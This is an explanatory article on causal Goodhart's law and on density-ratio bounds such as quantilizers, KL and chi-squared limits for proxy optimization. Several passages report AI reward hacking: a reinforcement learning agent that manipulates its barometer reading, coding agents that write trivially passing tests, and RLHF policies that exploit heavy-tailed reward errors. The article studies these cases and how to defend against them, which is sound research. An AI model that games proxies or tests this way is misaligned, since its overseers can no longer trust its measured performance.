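# Causal Goodhart: when optimizing a metric changes the population it measures

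## Goodhart's law and the difference between selecting and intervening

Goodhart's law says that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody uses it to control an outcome. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure falls on it "for control purposes". Many people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law covers several different failures. In causal Goodhart, an action changes the process that linked the measure to what people wanted.

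Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* (2018) recounts how central banks in the early 1970s began targeting the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the definition of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had failed, and in most countries the chosen one had failed worst. Goodhart describes his remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation, and the failures do have other possible explanations. The oil shock of 1973–74 disturbed all the relationships at once, and a measure chosen for its unusually steady record will probably look less steady afterwards even if no one targets it. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, reports a comparison by Andersen of several developed economies. In each, the targeted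 definition of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones, which suggests that people were responding to the target.

Two related ideas date from the same years. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under the next. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of this critique, and adds that the authorities may also change their own behaviour to claim success. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor.

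### Two ways to get a high reading

Suppose someone wants to go for a walk in the sun. Sunshine is the goal, V, and a barometer reading is the proxy, U, the measured quantity that stands in for the goal. High air pressure tends to produce both a high reading and fine weather, so the two go together in past records. The recorded days, from before anyone acted on the barometer, make up the reference distribution, P₀.

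The walker can select by waiting for a day with a high reading and going out then. Selection means choosing among existing cases by their proxy value, without altering how the cases arise. The walker can instead intervene by pressing a button that sets the needle to "high". An intervention is an action that sets a variable or alters how it comes about.

The difference is easy to put in numbers. Take the figures from Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which contains a toy version of this problem. Pressure is high half the time, the barometer is right nine times in ten, and the weather follows the pressure nine times in ten. A high reading then means sun with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a press of the button the chance of sun is 0.5, the same as on any other day. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

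P(V = sun | U = high) = 0.82

P(V = sun | do(U = high)) = 0.5

The first line describes days on which someone observes a high reading. In the second, do(U = high) means deleting every arrow into U in the causal diagram, fixing U at "high", and leaving the rest unchanged. Pressure no longer affects the reading, so the reading carries no information about pressure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point for policies that a positive correlation between proxy and goal in a reference distribution does not imply that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected goal.

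### Garrabrant's four types

*Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a blog post by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provides the standard classification. It distinguishes four ways a proxy fails under optimization and illustrates each with an example about height and basketball.

- Regressional: choosing for a high proxy also chooses for the error in the proxy. (A random seven-footer is probably not as good as the best player, who is 6′3″.)
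- Causal: the correlation is not causal in the needed direction, so raising the proxy may not raise the goal. (Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball.)
- Extremal: cases with an extreme proxy value may differ in kind from the ordinary cases in which the correlation held. (The tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.)
- Adversarial: optimizing the proxy gives others a reason to attach their own goals to it. (Aspiring professionals lie about their height.)

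*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply on the same forum, objects that the regressional type is hardly Goodhart's law, because an imperfect measure was imperfect before anyone used it and, in simple cases, using it makes it no worse. It also points out that three of the types have statistical definitions, while the adversarial type depends on who is involved. This inconsistency causes problems for the causal type later on.

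### Garrabrant's model of the causal type

In Garrabrant's model, an observer sees a correlation between U and V because either V causes U or a third variable causes both. If someone then raises U without acting on V or the shared cause, V does not change.

He also gives a test that separates this type from the other three, which is to sample a world that already has a high proxy value instead of causing one. If the problem disappears, it was causal Goodhart. In the barometer example, a walker who goes out on naturally high readings still gets rained on 18% of the time because the barometer and the weather are both noisy, and this loss is regressional. The further drop in the chance of staying dry, from 0.82 to 0.5, is causal because it occurs only when somebody presses the button.

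Some problems are therefore immune to causal Goodhart. Garrabrant's example is picking an algorithm by its score on test inputs when the goal is good performance on random inputs. Picking an algorithm does not change how well it performs. When people do have to change the proxy, he recommends first inferring the causal structure and checking that the proxy causes the goal. David Manheim, who later wrote a paper with Garrabrant on the subject, is less hopeful about this approach. His *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) argues that even randomized trials do not identify causal structure well unless they test every combination of factors, which is rarely feasible.

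In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example. He wrote that most AI systems did not act in environments where the problem would arise, and that where they did, the error was easy to avoid. Ashton's barometer was an attempt to supply an example. A simulated dog decides whether to go out, with or without a coat, and may first wait or press the button. A walk without a coat earns 8 points in sun and loses 8 in rain. Ashton trained two off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithms on the problem, ten times each, with the true pressure hidden. A2C, which learns only from the policy it is currently following, ended up waiting for a high reading in all ten runs and averaged 4.15 points. DQN, which learns from stored experience gathered under older policies, ended up pressing the button whenever the reading was low and then walking out without a coat in all ten runs, and averaged 2.05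 points. A coatless walk after a press averages zero points because sun and rain are then equally likely.

Ashton guesses that DQN's stored experience doesn't record the preceding action, so genuine high readings are mixed with manufactured ones. This also limits what the experiment can show, because the agent could not see whether it had just pressed the button. Ashton concedes that adding past actions to the agent's inputs might fix the problem. Still, the error arose in ordinary training, and Garrabrant had not been able to give an example of that.

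*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the term "causal Goodhart" to coding agents. Unit tests usually accompany correct code because careful developers write both, but a language model can produce passing tests without that care. The paper classifies trivially passing tests, written to maximize coverage, as extremal Goodhart, although the two behaviours look nearly identical. Garrabrant's test would distinguish them. If projects whose developers wrote a great many tests for their own reasons also have good code, then the problem is how the agent reached high coverage, not the high coverage itself.

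### Where the intervention lands

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the causal type by where the "regulator" (whoever is optimizing) intervenes in the causal diagram.

The regulator may act on a variable X that drives both the goal and the metric, each with some independent noise. While X varies, the metric tracks the goal. If the regulator fixes X at its maximum, only the independent noise still varies, so the metric no longer tracks the goal. In the paper's example, a teacher drills general test-taking skills in students who sit two correlated tests. Scores on both may well rise, but the correlation between them is likely to fall, because one of the traits behind it has changed. Such an intervention can advance the goal at first, but it causes harm later if someone keeps selecting by a metric that has lost most of its information.

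The regulator may instead act on an intermediary variable on the path from goal to metric. Suppose learning determines a student's exam answers and the answers determine the score. Supplying the answers raises the score without changing learning, and score and learning are then independent.

The third possibility is metric manipulation, in which the regulator sets the metric directly, as the teacher who alters grades and the walker with the button both do. It makes no difference how the goal and metric were connected beforehand, since the intervention removes every influence on the metric except the regulator's own. The more recent *On the strength of Goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) instead sorts the cases into confounding, a structure it calls mirror confounding, and a cascading structure, so the three subtypes should not be taken as final.

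Every form of causal Goodhart requires an intervention; a mistaken causal diagram is not enough. Manheim and Garrabrant describe several cases in which a regulator overlooks a shared cause or an intermediary but only selects, and they classify the resulting losses as regressional or extremal.

Causal Goodhart can occur even when the causal diagram is correct, as Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example shows. A planner uses an accurate model of wind speeds across a region to decide where to build windmills. Because windmills take energy out of the wind, building enough of them in one area can change the wind there enough to make the model inaccurate. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this requires neither uncertainty nor a misunderstanding of the original relationship.

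Manheim's post of the same year seems to conflict with this, because it says that causal Goodhart "is always a mistake of understanding". The two statements are compatible if the first is about whether the old relationship between site and wind speed fails, and Manheim's is about whether the planner loses money as a result. The relationship fails whatever the planner believes, but a planner who knows how windmills slow the wind can allow for it and build fewer. Manheim's example of a mistake of understanding is the killing of crop-eating birds. The birds also ate insects, so removing them changed how birds and harvests were related. He expects AI systems to make such mistakes mainly after deployment, because in tests people have usually restricted the available actions to ones whose effects they understand.

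### Two senses of the term

The barometer and the windmills both count as causal Goodhart, but they are different problems.

The barometer reading is correlated with the weather but doesn't cause it, so the correlation fails under intervention. The intervention changes neither the weather nor how barometers work. The walker has confused P(V | U) with P(V | do(U)), and anyone who knows the causal diagram can compute the right quantity and see that pressing the button won't change the weather.

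In the windmill example, using the metric changes the population it describes. The intervention is adopting the rule "build where the model shows strong wind", which changes the joint distribution from P(U, V) to P(U, V | do(rule in use)). The old diagram is not enough to predict the new distribution, which also depends on how the world responds to the rule and how that response grows as people apply the rule more widely. From here on, unqualified "causal Goodhart" refers to this second sense.

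The second sense also exposes a gap in the sampling test. A lender who ranks loan applicants by a score, without changing anyone's file, only selects. The lender passes the test when applicants have never heard of the score, but next year's applicants have. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models this situation. A statistician fits a prediction rule to unaltered data from one group and publishes it, and a later group, knowing the rule, alters its data at some cost to score better. People alter the most heavily weighted inputs the most. The metric can sometimes be repaired. In the version where the cost depends only on the absolute size of the alteration, everybody inflates by the same amount, and a statistician who knows the costs can correct the predictions by subtracting a constant. The applicants still bear the cost of alterations that gain them nothing.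 So a public selection rule that is used repeatedly can act as an intervention on the people it sorts, and formal bounds that treat optimization purely as a reweighting of P₀ do not cover that.

Much of the literature would classify the loan applicants as a case of adversarial Goodhart. Garrabrant does so for people who learn which metric is used to judge them and game it, and he considers the adversarial type the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. This classification follows from Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, which call a collapse causal if the regulator's action brings it about and adversarial if an agent with different goals does. The types therefore differ by who causes the collapse, and knowing the type gives little information about how the link between metric and goal breaks.

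Manheim and Garrabrant place the cobra effect under the adversarial heading, and in the same passage they call it a form of causal Goodhart by metric manipulation. In the story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill them and collect it. The goal was fewer cobras, and the metric was carcasses handed in. Before the reward existed, breeding had not affected the number of carcasses. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent who finds a cause like this, which the regulator had not observed or had assumed was constant, and changes it to raise the metric. Manheim later generalized the point in a comment on the forum critique, where he wrote that every failure among several agents is fundamentally a single-agent failure mode, triggered by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, the breeders differ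 from the windmill planner in their motives, but the cobra count and the wind map both went wrong because somebody put them to use.

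## How density-ratio bounds work when the reference distribution is fixed

Selection changes only how often each kind of case appears. Suppose a lender accepts the half of applicants with the better credit scores. The reference distribution P₀ describes all applicants, and the optimized distribution Q describes those accepted. The density ratio w = dQ/dP₀ is how many times as likely a case is under Q as under P₀. Here w is 2 for an applicant in the top half and 0 for everyone else.

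Several research groups have used this ratio to limit the damage that optimizing a proxy can do. They restrict different features of w, but all assume that P₀ stays fixed during optimization.

### The covariance identity

Write E₀ for an average over P₀ and E_Q for an average over Q. Averaging the goal V over Q is the same as averaging over P₀ and counting each case w times:

E_Q[V] = E₀[wV]

The ratio w averages 1 over P₀, because the probabilities in Q must sum to 1. So E₀[V] equals E₀[w] · E₀[V], and subtracting it gives

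E_Q[V] − E₀[V] = E₀[wV] − E₀[w] · E₀[V] = Cov₀(w, V)

The change in the mean of the goal V equals the covariance, over the reference distribution, between the density ratio and V. Selection therefore raises the mean of V to the extent that the cases it favours already had higher V. The same identity holds for the proxy U.

The rest of this section uses the example of a lender who selects borrowers by credit score. Let V be 1 if a borrower repays and 0 otherwise, and let U be 1 for a good score and 0 for a bad one. In the reference distribution, each is 1 for half of borrowers and the two agree for 80% of them, so their correlation is r = 0.6. If the lender accepts only borrowers with good scores, w is 2 for good scores and 0 for bad ones. Borrowers who have good scores and repay make up 0.4 of the reference distribution, so E_Q[V] = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The repayment rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8,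 and this increase of 0.3 equals Cov₀(w, V).

People use proxies because they can't observe V for every case, which means they can't compute this covariance directly. The practical question is how bad the covariance could be, given something they do know about w.

### Capping the ratio

The simplest restriction is a cap on the largest value of w. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a type of agent around such a cap and called it a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the agent starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes each action in that fraction 1/q times as likely as before and reduces the probability of every other action to zero.

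The guarantee follows in one line. For any cost c that is never negative,

E_Q[c] = E₀[wc] ≤ (1/q) · E₀[c]

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore incurs at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. If ordinary traders' actions crash the market one time in a million, an agent that quantilizes over those actions at 1% crashes it at most one time in ten thousand, even if its utility function omits crashes. Taylor also showed that no strategy under the same cost limit has a higher expected utility. Since w averages 1 and cannot exceed 1/q, expected utility is highest when all the weight is on the top-ranked actions.

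This argument requires that the proxy U leave out only a cost c from the true goal V, so that V = U − c. The forum post *When to use quantilization* states this condition and gives a reason to expect the cost to be small under the base distribution. A teacher who writes down a reward may forget some possible failures, but should not leave out the mistakes they often make.

The cap doesn't use any correlation between proxy and goal, so it is weak when failures are common. In the loan example, accepting only borrowers with U = 1 is quantilizing at q = 0.5. Half of the reference borrowers default, so the cap on the default rate among accepted borrowers is twice that, or 1, while the actual rate is 0.2.

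MIRI also notes that the guarantee depends heavily on the choice of base distribution and that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason may be that density ratios multiply across rounds. An agent that quantilizes at 10% in three independent rounds can make a particular sequence of actions 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

### Limiting the variance or the average logarithm

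A less strict option is to limit the variance of w over P₀, known as the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(Q ‖ P₀) = E₀[(w − 1)²] = E_Q[w] − 1

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the goal's mean changes by at most σ_V · √χ², where σ_V is the goal's standard deviation under P₀. A few cases may have a very large ratio, provided they are rare enough to keep the ratio's variance small.

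The most common choice in machine learning is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of w over the optimized distribution:

KL(Q ‖ P₀) = E_Q[log w]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Developers penalize it when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to score well on a reward model fitted to human judgements. The penalty keeps the trained model close to the original one.

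Best-of-n sampling shows how far apart the maximum density ratio, the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence can be. A system draws n candidate answers from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If ties never happen, an answer at percentile p (as a fraction) has density ratio w = n · pⁿ⁻¹, which reaches n at p = 1. The usual formula for the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be smaller. For chi-squared, a more general bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives (n−1)²/(2n−1).

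| Candidates drawn (n) | Cap on w | Bound on chi-squared | Bound on KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 16 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 49 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499 | 5.9 |

The loan example falls below these bounds because it has many ties. Drawing two applicants and keeping the one with the better score yields a good score three times in four, so w is 1.5 for good scores and 0.5 for bad ones. The KL divergence is 0.13 nats, below the bound of 0.19.

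Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 1,000 multiplies the chi-squared bound by nearly 70 and the KL bound by a little over 3. Because the logarithm in KL grows slowly, a KL limit does little to stop an optimizer from making a few rare cases enormously more likely.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether this matters depends on how bad the rare cases are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as U = V + X, where X is the error, and ask what a KL penalty achieves when the error is heavy-tailed and when it is light-tailed.

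Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the reference distribution, for x above 1. Errors above a million then have probability 10⁻¹⁸. An optimizer that raises this probability to one in 100,000 adds more than 10 to the average error, with a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.0003 nats. It can get the same increase with an arbitrarily small divergence by moving even less probability further into the tail. If the error instead exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, adding 10 to the average error this way requires a divergence of about 10 nats, and going further into the tail doesn't reduce it.

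Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policies have arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and a KL divergence from that model arbitrarily close to zero. If the goal is light-tailed, such policies are no better on the goal than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The proof doesn't require the error to be independent of the goal, but the reassuring counterpart does. If the error and the goal are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the expected goal without bound.

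The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family among many high-scoring policies and say the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They think trouble is likely if a developer holds KL at a fixed value, since a policy that already earns a large reward by occasional hacking loses little reward when its ordinary answers get worse. A bounded or light-tailed reward function would prevent the problem.

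They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found light ones. In the most direct test, they searched for the token sequences that the larger model scored highest. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the original model, yet would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, both models are small by current standards, and a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error.

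In the example above, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, while the KL divergence is 0.0003. A chi-squared limit therefore prevents this kind of failure whenever the error has finite variance.

Other work on heavy tails instead models optimization as keeping only cases whose proxy exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. At any threshold, this is quantilizing with q equal to the fraction of cases that pass. The cap on w is 1/q, so raising the threshold gradually removes the cap.

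El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how well proxy and goal correlate among the selected cases, mostly assuming that error and goal are independent. If the overall correlation is 0.99 and both error and goal are normally distributed, much of the correlation remains until the selected fraction falls to roughly 2 in 100 billion. With power-law errors and the same overall correlation, the paper's rule of thumb is to select no fewer than the top 14%, because the correlation may turn negative below that. Selecting the top 1% safely would require an overall correlation of about 0.99995.

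Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. When error and goal are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal keeps rising in proportion to the threshold, whatever their correlation. The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases still falls to zero. They call this benign Goodhart, and it shows that a vanishing correlation does not prove harm.

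In the heavy-tailed example, a lighter error tail does more harm, the opposite of what one would expect from the earlier work. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal among the selected cases shrinks towards zero, its minimum, roughly as (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹, where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. At m = 10η, this gives about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. This is a single, rather specially constructed example, but it shows that the tail of the error alone does not determine how bad the outcome is.

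### A guarantee that uses the correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) combines a chi-squared limit with the correlation between proxy and goal that made the proxy attractive. It studies reinforcement learning, where an agent moves through states and takes actions according to a policy. Each case is a state-action pair, and the reference distribution comes from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The paper counts a policy as reward hacking if it was optimized for a correlated proxy and achieves less of the goal than the base policy does.

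In this report's notation, Theorem 5.1 is

[J(π, V) − J(π₀, V)] / σ_V ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, U) − J(π₀, U)] / σ_U − √[(1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π ‖ μ₀)] }

- π is the new policy and π₀ the base policy.
- V is the true reward and U the proxy reward, each a function of state and action.
- μ_π and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the two policies, meaning the share of time each spends on every state-action pair, with later steps discounted. They play the parts of Q and P₀.
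- J(π, V) is the average of V over μ_π, and likewise for the other three.
- σ_V and σ_U are the standard deviations of V and U over μ₀.
- r is the correlation between U and V over μ₀, and must be positive.
- χ² is the chi-squared divergence, here the variance of w = μ_π/μ₀.

The theorem also requires absolute continuity, which means the new policy must never visit a state-action pair that the base policy never visits. Otherwise, computing w would require dividing by zero.

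The proof starts by rescaling U and V to u and v, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under μ₀. Then u − rv has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the covariance identity and Cauchy–Schwarz, moving from μ₀ to μ_π raises the mean of u − rv by at most √[(1 − r²) · χ²], and rearranging this bound gives the theorem.

For the lender who accepts only U = 1, the proxy rises from 0.5 to 1, which is one standard deviation, and χ² is 1. The theorem guarantees a gain in the goal of at least (1 − √0.64)/0.6 = 0.33 standard deviations. The goal actually rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which is 0.6 standard deviations.

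Now suppose an optimizer has access to more than the score and selects only borrowers who have good scores and will default. The proxy gain is still one standard deviation, but the divergence differs from the previous case because these borrowers are a tenth of the reference distribution, which makes w 10 and χ² 9. The lower bound falls to −2.3 standard deviations, and the actual change is −1.

The theorem offers a way to avoid reward hacking, but it does not guarantee improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves on the base policy in both proxy and goal, yet the lower bound is not positive for any policy. The absolute-continuity condition also rules out a guarantee for any improvement that depends on doing something the base policy never does.

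### What the experiments found

The theorem suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ² between occupancy measures. The KL penalty in RLHF instead compares action probabilities one state at a time. The two comparisons coincide for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ over many steps. In a simulator of diabetes patients, Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that mainly rewards saving money on insulin, while the true reward is the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step barely differs from the base policy in its actions, but it gradually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

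The scores below are true rewards, where higher (closer to zero) is better. Each is the median of five training runs. For the penalties, the scores are from the strength that worked best.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
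| KL on state-action pairs | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on state-action pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Optimizing the glucose proxy without a penalty made the outcome about eight times worse than under the base policy. With the chi-squared penalty, the policy came close to what training on the true reward achieves. Most of that improvement comes from comparing occupancy measures, since KL does almost as well as chi-squared when applied to state-action pairs. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on states alone scored best, at −10.24. Chi-squared also beat KL in the RLHF experiment, 16.94 to 16.81, but the gap is smaller than the spread between KL runs. The "true" reward in that experiment was a larger reward model.

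A bigger reservation is that Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward that way would have less need for a proxy.

### The robust version

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumptions and look for the policy that does best in the worst case. Among all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy, they find the one that is worst for a given policy, and then train the policy against it. In standard deviations of the goal, and with u again as the rescaled proxy, their guarantee is

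gain ≥ r · E_Q[u] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_Q[u]²)

One can see where this comes from by splitting the rescaled goal into v = ru + e, where e is the part uncorrelated with the proxy over P₀. The covariance identity then gives

E_Q[v] = r · E_Q[u] + Cov₀(w, e)

The first term is known exactly. The component of w proportional to u has no covariance with e, so Cauchy–Schwarz is applied only to the remaining variance of w, which is χ² − E_Q[u]². The earlier theorem uses all of χ², including the part that raised the proxy.

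In the loan example, w depends on the score alone, so the penalty is zero and the bound equals the actual gain of 0.6 standard deviations. However, the newer bound guarantees a gain only when the older one does, and vice versa, since both are positive exactly when E_Q[u] exceeds √[(1 − r²) · χ²]. The newer result gives a better estimate of the gain and a different training objective, but it doesn't certify any additional policies.

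Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in their test environments, and competitive true rewards. Some of the worst-case advantage is expected, because they trained their policies on the worst case. In a more informative test, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulators. Their main method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

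They also found that policies from the earlier method sometimes visited state-action pairs outside the reference policy's range, which violates the theorem's condition. The method's neural network for estimating w had not been trained long enough to flag these pairs, and longer training reduced the problem. In their own evaluation, they excluded trajectories containing such pairs and reported separately how common the pairs were, so the worst-case figures omit the cases the guarantee doesn't cover.

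Neither method has a principled way to find r when the true reward is unobserved. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. For any policy that raises the proxy, the guarantee grows with r, so a developer who overestimates r will also overestimate the guarantee.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

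The split E_Q[v] = r · E_Q[u] + Cov₀(w, e) also separates two of Garrabrant's types.

The factor r measures the effect of regressional Goodhart. When the lender's proxy rises by one standard deviation, the goal rises by only 0.6 standard deviations, because some bad borrowers received good scores. If selection depends only on the proxy, and the average goal is linear in the proxy, then Cov₀(w, e) is zero and this shrinkage is the whole loss. In that case, harder selection still raises the goal, but by fewer standard deviations than it raises the proxy.

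In extremal Goodhart, Cov₀(w, e) is negative, because selection favours unusual cases in which the goal is lower than the overall trend predicts. We can add to the loan example a group that makes up one in a thousand applicants. They all have a score of 2 and none repay, perhaps because a perfect score is nearly always a forgery. This lowers the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.59, and accepting everyone with a score of at least 1 still gives a repayment rate of 0.80. Accepting only applicants with a score of 2 gives a repayment rate of zero, with w = 1,000 and χ² = 999. Theorem 5.1 then gives a lower bound of about −38 standard deviations, which is too low to offer any assurance. If such applicants had never appeared in the reference distribution, w would be undefined for them and the theorem would not apply.

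Heavy-tailed errors make regressional and extremal Goodhart harder to distinguish. The loss comes from selecting for error, as in the regressional type, but the straight-line relationship also fails at high proxy values, as in the extremal type.

Because r barely changed in this example, it can't be used to tell where selection starts to do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate this point in advance for general-purpose AI, and that developers should therefore accept a principled limit on optimization. Maier and colleagues think harm is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because the errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. The mathematics they rely on doesn't establish how common those conditions are, and the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found are some evidence against their view. A developer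 who knows r but not where harm begins can still compute a limit on χ² below which the goal has not fallen. But this calculation treats P₀ and r as fixed, as do Maier and colleagues, although they expect AI systems to change the data those systems encounter.

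## Where the fixed reference distribution fails

In the loan example, the lender raised the repayment rate from 0.5 to 0.8 by choosing among borrowers who already had scores. Changing borrowers' scores can produce the same density ratio on the score without producing the same repayments.

### Setting every score to "good"

Suppose instead that a clerk changes every score on file to "good" and the lender accepts everyone. Good scores are now twice as common as in the reference distribution and bad ones never occur, so the ratio on U is 2 for good scores and 0 for bad ones, as it was under selection. But editing a file doesn't change whether anyone repays, so the repayment rate stays at 0.5.

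The two cases differ once the ratio covers both the score and the outcome.

| Score and outcome | Reference share | Share after selecting U = 1 | w | Share after setting U = 1 | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, repays | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Good, defaults | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Bad, repays | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, defaults | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the clerk's edit, the chi-squared divergence on the pair (U, V) is 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 2.125. Theorem 5.1 gives a lower bound of (1 − √(0.64 × 2.125))/0.6 = −0.28 standard deviations. The actual change is zero, which is consistent with this bound. Computing the divergence from U alone gives χ² = 1 and a false lower bound of +0.33.

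The sharper bound from Liu and colleagues fails by a larger margin if misused in this way. On the full pair it gives −0.25, which is correct and slightly better than −0.28. From U alone it gives +0.60, because it subtracts no penalty when the ratio appears to depend only on the score.

Checking the score against past repayments would not have caught this, because the score does predict repayment when nobody edits it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that people need to validate a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide.

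### When a ratio on recorded variables is enough

Let X stand for whatever the lender records about each case. The density ratio for X and V together is a product of two factors:

w(x, v) = [Q(x) / P₀(x)] · [Q(v | x) / P₀(v | x)]

The lender can calculate the first factor from records. The second factor equals 1 in every case only if optimization leaves the distribution of V given X unchanged. Intervention does not guarantee this, but selection on X does when P₀ is fixed, because a lender who looks only at X treats everyone with the same X alike.

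The size of the resulting error is easy to write down. Let m₀(x) be the average goal among reference cases with X = x, and m_Q(x) the same average under Q. Someone who reweights the reference data by the first factor predicts E_Q[m₀(X)], while the true mean is E_Q[m_Q(X)]. The prediction is therefore wrong by

E_Q[m_Q(X) − m₀(X)]

When the clerk edits the files, the repayment rate among people with good scores falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The error is −0.3, which cancels the whole predicted gain.

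In machine learning, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of X, and concept shift, or outcome shift, is a change in the distribution of the outcome given X. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits any change in a model's average loss into a covariate part and an outcome part. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that concept shift is the main source of lost performance across a wide range of real distribution shifts. That evidence covers shifts from any cause, though, and doesn't show how many came from people using the model.

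Leaving variables out can also make a developer underestimate the χ² divergence, but never overestimate it. The ratio on X is an average of the finer ratios on X and V, and averaging cannot increase variance. In the loan example, omitting V lowers the estimate from 2.125 to 1.

### Applicants who respond to the score

Clerks rarely rewrite a whole file, but applicants often have reason to change their own scores. Suppose the lender announces that it requires a good score, and a share g of the 40% who have bad scores and would default then get good scores but still default. This is gaming, a response that raises the proxy without advancing the goal.

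The lender now accepts 0.5 + 0.4g of applicants, of whom 0.4 repay, so the repayment rate among accepted borrowers is

0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4g)

With no gaming, this is 0.8. It falls to 0.57 at g = 0.5 and reaches the reference rate of 0.5 at g = 0.75. If everyone in the group games the score, it is 0.44, so the lender would do better to lend at random.

At g = 1, the lender accepts 90% of applicants. Relative to the people who actually apply, the density ratio is at most 1.11 and χ² is 0.11, compared with 2 and 1 when there is no gaming. The lender therefore selects most weakly at g = 1, where selection does the most harm. Lending less wouldn't help. If the lender could fund only half of the applicants and chose them by lottery from those with good scores, 44% of borrowers would still repay.

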